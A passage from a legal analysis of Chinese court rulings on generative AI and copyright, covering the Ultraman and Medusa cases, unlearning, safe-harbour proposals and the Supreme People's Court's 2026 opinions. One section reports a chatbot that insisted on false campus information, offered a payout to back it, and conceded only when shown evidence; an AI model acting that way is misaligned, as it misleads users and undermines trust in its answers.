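Even if SCLA had sued the developer and proved that the training infringed its rights, deleting the pictures from the dataset would not have stopped the existing model from drawing Ultraman. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and deleting the files afterwards leaves those numbers unchanged. The deletion SCLA requested would have mattered mainly for future models.

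The developer could change the existing model by training it again without the pictures, which may be very expensive. It could instead attempt "unlearning", altering the trained model so that it behaves as though it had never learned from certain data. This is usually cheaper, but it can leave traces of the character or damage the model's ability to draw similar things. A court would have to decide how much cost and damage one infringed character justifies, and whether filters would protect the owner well enough.

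The first practical obstacle to deletion is finding the material. Xiong notes that third parties collect and organise much of the training data, so providers have limited knowledge of it. He also argues that, after training, nobody can yet reliably connect a particular infringing output with particular training data. This is a stronger objection to deleting individual files than to removing a famous character. A developer that can search its training data for every picture labelled "Ultraman" does not need to know which ones contributed to an infringing output, although the search would miss unlabelled fan art.

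An order covering all Ultraman material might also be too broad. Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI generated content and copyright infringement in China* reports that the Hangzhou court refused such an order because some uses of the character are lawful.

Huang and Yang (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, propose a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, which would differ for training and output. Some providers would then not have to carry out unlearning at all.

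| Stage | What the provider would have to do | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Disclose information, identify and respect owners' reservations of rights, obtain no direct economic benefit and pay collective compensation | Use of works without prior permission, and no duty to make the model unlearn them |
| Output | Handle complaints, remove duplicate copies of works from the data, reduce overfitting, counter malicious prompting and filter works on request | Protection from liability under abstract standards of infringement |

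Overfitting means a model has learned some training examples so closely that it tends to reproduce them. Repeated copies of a picture in the training data make this more likely. Only a company with access to the data and the model can correct either problem. A website in Tab's position could handle complaints and filter, but it would depend on its supplier to correct the overfitting and remove the duplicates.

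Under the proposal, an owner's request would trigger filtering, which answers Ghosh's question more clearly than the Guangzhou ruling does. The proposal is also based on the view that money may be a better remedy than unlearning when a model has learned from millions of works. Owners would lose some control, however. If Tsuburaya had not reserved its rights before training, for example, it could claim a share of the compensation and ask for filters, but it could not make a qualifying developer remove Ultraman from the model.

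Much would depend on how courts interpret the condition about economic benefit. A developer that charges websites for each picture earns money whenever a user asks for Ultraman. If courts treated that as a direct benefit from the works, few commercial developers would qualify, and courts would again face the question of unlearning for most paid models.

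## How later courts and the Supreme People's Court have judged providers

In September 2024, seven months after the Guangzhou ruling, SCLA won a second Ultraman case in the Hangzhou Internet Court, against Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology. An appeal court upheld the decision that December. SCLA sued over the same character and claimed the same sum as in Guangzhou, but the Hangzhou court held the company liable only for contributing to its users' infringement.

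### Ultraman models made by users

Users of the Hangzhou platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained LoRA models on them and shared the results. A LoRA model is a small add-on that makes an image model reproduce a particular character or style. It leaves the main model's numbers unchanged and adds a correction, which is stored compactly as two narrow tables that are multiplied together. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, two tables eight numbers wide hold the correction in 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A user can train a LoRA model from a few pictures and publish it as a separate file, which other users can load to generate Ultraman in new poses.

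Ran and colleagues report that the court found no direct infringement, because "the users issued commands determining the content generated and its intended audience". The company had not uploaded the reference pictures or published the infringing ones. There was no evidence that it had conspired with users or trained its own base model on Ultraman.

On contributory infringement, the court began with the limits of what a provider can do. A provider cannot fully control what its models generate or what users put into them, and it has no general duty to screen everything in advance. It is liable only if it was at fault for a specific infringement. The court considered these factors in judging fault:

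- the kind of service
- the fame of the work and how obvious the infringement was
- how widely generative AI could spread the infringement
- the provider's business model and how it profited
- whether the provider had taken reasonable preventive measures of its own accord

The second factor favours the owners of famous characters. Anyone who looks through the platform will recognise an Ultraman model, but a model of a little-known illustrator's character could stay there until the illustrator complains.

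The court found that the company had not taken reasonable care to protect SCLA's right of dissemination, which the Guangzhou court had not ruled on. It awarded RMB 30,000 and ordered the company to remove the published pictures and models. It refused to order the deletion of all Ultraman material, because users might lawfully study or enjoy unpublished pictures they had stored, and the owner or its licensees might also use such pictures.

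Removal is practical on a platform of this kind because the company can delete a LoRA file without changing the base model. Tab had no such file to delete, because its supplier's model could draw Ultraman without any add-on.

### The Medusa case

On 3 November 2025 the Shanghai Jinshan District Court decided a case about a character called Medusa. The platform again hosted models made by users, but this court held the user liable and not the platform, partly because the platform had a complaint mechanism and terms on intellectual property.

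Tab had taken neither precaution. The Guangzhou court would have considered them only when setting damages, whereas in Jinshan they helped the platform avoid liability. They were only part of the Jinshan court's reasoning, though, so a platform that had a complaints form but also promoted models of a famous character might still lose.

The Jinshan result is less favorable to copyright owners. An individual user may be hard to trace and unable to pay much, and winning against one user does not stop others from uploading similar models. The owner then depends on the platform's complaint mechanism.

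Lawyers were still referring to these early cases in late 2026. The law firm Jincheng Tongda's compliance checklist for companies that train models, *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (2026), covers the standards from three cases on AI-generated content, including Ultraman and Medusa.

### A chatbot's false answer

In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered to pay RMB 100,000 if it was wrong. It conceded the error only when the user showed it the university's admissions information, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for RMB 9,999.

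The court held that the offer did not bind the company. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent. The company also argued that it had met its duty of care and that the user had suffered no loss. The court dismissed the claim. Other accounts date the dismissal to December 2025, but Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026 and says that neither side appealed.

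Liang describes the courts' approach as a fault-based framework aligned with the Interim Measures. The Guangzhou court also used the measures to assess fault, but only after it had found infringement. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because the claims were different. A copyright owner has an exclusive right and can ask a court to stop others from using the work. Nobody has such a right over descriptions of a university's campuses, so the user could complain only of harm from relying on a careless answer.

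Providers sometimes lose such cases. *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026), published in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, People's Court Daily, mentions one in which a court held the provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge.

### Strict liability or fault?

Ran and colleagues suggest that the Guangzhou ruling may have applied strict liability, in contrast to the fault-based inquiry in Hangzhou. Their reading fits the order to stop, but Chinese courts usually grant such orders without proof of fault. The harder question is whether Tab's operator did the copying. The Guangzhou court treated the operator as the copier, while the Hangzhou court treated users of the platform in its case as the people who determined the content.

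| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Medusa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the character | Another company's model, prompted with little more than a name | LoRA models trained by users | Models made by users |
| Provider's liability | Direct | Contributory | None |
| Where fault or precautions mattered | Damages | Liability | Liability |
| Damages against provider | RMB 10,000 | RMB 30,000 | None |

The facts explain much of the difference. Tab's user supplied only a name, and the rest came from a model the operator had chosen and offered to the public. In Hangzhou, users supplied pictures of the character and trained the add-on that reproduced it. The operator can reasonably be called the copier in the first case, and the users in the second.

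But the factual differences between the cases do not fully explain why the courts reasoned differently. Tab's users also issued commands that determined the model's output, and Tab's operator could not fully control a model it rented. If the Hangzhou judges had applied their statements about control to Tab, they might well have rejected direct infringement there too.

Tab would probably still have been found at fault under the Hangzhou test, because Ultraman is famous, the copying was obvious, the site sold memberships and the operator took no preventive measures until SCLA sued. But contributory infringement also requires a direct infringer, and it is not clear that Tab had one. The Hangzhou users published their models and pictures, which clearly affected the right of dissemination. A Tab user might have generated one picture and kept it private, and Chinese copyright law allows people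 to use published works for personal study, research or enjoyment. SCLA generated the pictures in evidence itself, and it did not infringe by doing so because it held an exclusive licence.

If every user had a lawful private purpose, there would be no infringement for the operator to contribute to, even though it was selling access to a system that made Ultraman pictures on request. If the operator is treated as the copier, it can be liable even when its users are not infringing.

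### Borrowing the safe harbour

Xiong proposes treating AI platforms like companies that store users' files, which would give them the safe harbour that other internet platforms have. A platform that receives a valid notice of infringement would have to take the necessary measures, and could avoid paying damages if it acted promptly. He argues that courts in China and abroad have long dealt with new online services by this kind of analogy. He accepts that AI platforms differ from file hosts in where their content comes from, how it arises and how people use it, but he thinks the comparison still works for liability.

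Notice and takedown works well for the Hangzhou platform, because an owner could point to a published LoRA model and the company could remove it. On Tab, the user received a new picture that the owner might never see, and taking down one picture would not stop the service from generating another. A notice to such a service has to cover future pictures, which is why Xiong's necessary measures can include changing the model.

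*生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* takes a harsher view, treating providers as both content producers and platform managers with a duty to review content. A provider that failed in this duty would normally bear supplementary liability, meaning it would cover an appropriate part of the loss and could then seek to recover that amount from the wrongdoer. If it knew or should have known of the infringement, it would be jointly liable and might face punitive damages. The article would still allow safe harbours in some types of case.

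This proposal gives providers a stronger reason to look for problems before anyone complains. But a small company that rents its model would struggle to meet a broad review duty, and the right to recover money from a user is of little use when the user is anonymous. The Hangzhou court's approach seems more workable for platforms that host users' models, because it requires them to take care but not to inspect everything.

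### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*. The 24 articles took effect that day and cover more than copyright, including deepfakes, personal information, self-driving cars and the use of AI in court.

The opinions are a judicial policy document. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that they create no new law but guide courts in applying existing statutes, and that they carry significant practical authority. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026) suggests that the court preferred opinions to a more formal judicial interpretation because interpretations have to last a long time and are often slow to draft. The drafters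 consulted local courts, government bodies, companies and selected scholars, but not the general public.

Under Article 3, courts must apply the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code unless a law expressly provides for no-fault or presumed-fault liability. Personal information may be an exception. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, argues for presuming fault when a company that processes personal information is responsible for false AI output about someone.

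To judge fault, Article 3 directs courts to consider:

- the setting in which people use the AI, and how autonomous it is
- how transparent the technology and the information about it are
- the potential risks and how far their effects reach
- what developers and providers did to prevent or reduce infringement, and what was technically possible
- how far users could foresee and control the harm

This test is broader than the Guangzhou court's three duties, and probably better. A court that asks which precautions were technically possible has to consider whether a filter or an output check could have prevented the picture. A missing label would still matter, but the court would struggle to treat it as equal to a missing filter.

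Article 3 is an obvious problem for the strict-liability reading of the Guangzhou ruling, but not necessarily for its result. Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code concerns people who cause damage through fault. Article 1167 separately lets a victim demand an end to an infringement that endangers their person or property, and it does not mention fault. A court could still order a service like Tab to stop without finding fault, and then require fault for damages, as the Guangzhou court did.

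### Who controlled the picture?

Article 12, on copyright, is a greater challenge to the Guangzhou reasoning. According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), it requires courts to decide the liability of the developer, the provider and the user by weighing the type of service, the features of the industry, the source of the training data, each party's degree of participation, the measures taken and the profits made.

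Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, explained the article at the press conference. He said that nobody escapes liability merely because AI generated the content, but that liability must match a party's control and duty of care, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). Courts should use the factors to determine whether and to what degree a party was at fault, then divide liability accordingly. One question he listed was who "fed" the model its training data.

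Some of these factors favor Tab's operator, which had supplied no training data and could not retrain the model. Others count against it, because it had chosen the supplier, sold memberships and done nothing to prevent infringement before SCLA sued. A court would probably still award damages, but it would have more reason to ask what the developer had done, a question the Guangzhou court never had to resolve.

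According to Li, Article 12 also provides that a user who knows or should know of an earlier work and generates something substantially similar infringes copyright, unless an exception such as fair use applies. This makes it harder to treat the operator as the only possible copier, but a court could still find that both the user and the operator infringed. The exception also leaves the problem of private users unresolved.

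### Notice and obvious infringement

Article 7 applies a version of the safe harbour to generative AI. When a service automatically generates content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, the provider is liable if it receives notice and fails to act promptly. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the complainant's true identity. If a user maliciously prompted the content, the user is liable too, and the measures required of the provider include stopping the output and blocking the relevant prompts.

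Those measures closely resemble what the Guangzhou court ordered against Tab, where the complaint came as a lawsuit. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reports that Si Yanli, deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, gave a practical reason for waiting for notice, which is that providers can hardly foresee what users will enter and cannot review every result individually.

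Article 7 covers personality rights, not copyright, so a provider cannot simply cite it in an Ultraman case. But People's Court Daily reports that the drafters saw generative AI infringement as highly similar to traditional online infringement. That reasoning would support a similar rule for copyright, which would help Xiong's argument.

Even then, a provider could not always wait for a notice. The court's judicial committee, its highest decision-making body for trials, said it did not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code. This article makes an online service jointly liable if it knows or should know of a user's infringement and fails to act. Chinese lawyers call it the "red flag" rule because it applies when the infringement is obvious. The rule could well apply to a site that generates an image of Ultraman whenever someone types his name, at least if the user is infringing.

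### Evidence from inside the model

The rules on evidence address the weakness in the Guangzhou court's finding of access. According to Li Jian, a copyright owner must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works, with scientific support if necessary.

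Accounts differ on how firm this duty is. Zhao writes that a developer "may be required" to produce the evidence, while Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* (2026) reports that courts should order it to do so. Yicai's wording is closer to Li's explanation. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that this duty was the opinions' biggest breakthrough because it lets courts see inside the "black box".

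This rule would have helped SCLA if it had sued the developer, which could have explained whether Ultraman pictures were in the training data. A court would not have needed to presume that anyone had watched the series on iQIYI. The rule is less useful against a company like Tab's operator, which has no training records. An owner may now do better to sue both the provider and the developer, and a provider has good reason to demand a contractual right to the developer's training records.

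Li Zonghui (2026), in *训练数据来源是判定AI侵权重要标尺*, likewise treats the source of training data as an important criterion for infringement. This criterion makes sense for a developer, which can choose its data, but it is a poor measure of the care taken by a website that receives only finished pictures.

### The questions left open

The court left two copyright questions unanswered because the people it consulted disagreed too much. One is whether AI-generated content can be a copyright work. Lower courts have ruled in some cases that it can. In *Lin Chen v. Hangzhou Gaosi Airdome Tech. Co.*, which Ran and colleagues describe, the claimant won after refining prompts and repeatedly generating images with Midjourney. Nobody did comparable work on Tab's illustrated Ultramen, so it remains doubtful whether they can be called adaptations.

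The other question is whether training on works without permission infringes copyright. Yicai summarises the arguments from a commentary that the drafters published with the opinions. Supporters of free use compare training to human learning, say it does not usually reproduce the works, and point to the cost of seeking permission from huge numbers of scattered owners. Opponents reply that models sometimes do reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the current fair-use rules do not cover training.

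Ultraman is a difficult example for the supporters because Tab's model reproduced him from his name alone. But the fact that a model can copy one famous character does not show that it can copy most of the works in its training data, so a court could penalise the copying without forbidding the training.

Ran and colleagues describe two theories that would allow training without changing the statute. Under the first, training breaks works into data for statistical analysis and does not use their expression, so copyright does not apply. This theory is harder to accept for a model that can reproduce that expression on request. Under the second, temporary copies in a computer's memory do not count as reproduction in Chinese law. This would help only developers that do not store the works permanently, and many training datasets are permanent collections.

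For now, the Supreme People's Court plans to guide judges on these questions through reference cases and answers on its internal question-and-answer platform. On 26 November 2026, the National Data Administration also published draft opinions for comment that would bar AI companies from infringing other people's copyright, privacy or trade secrets (Caiwen, 2026). Courts would still have to decide whether training infringes copyright.
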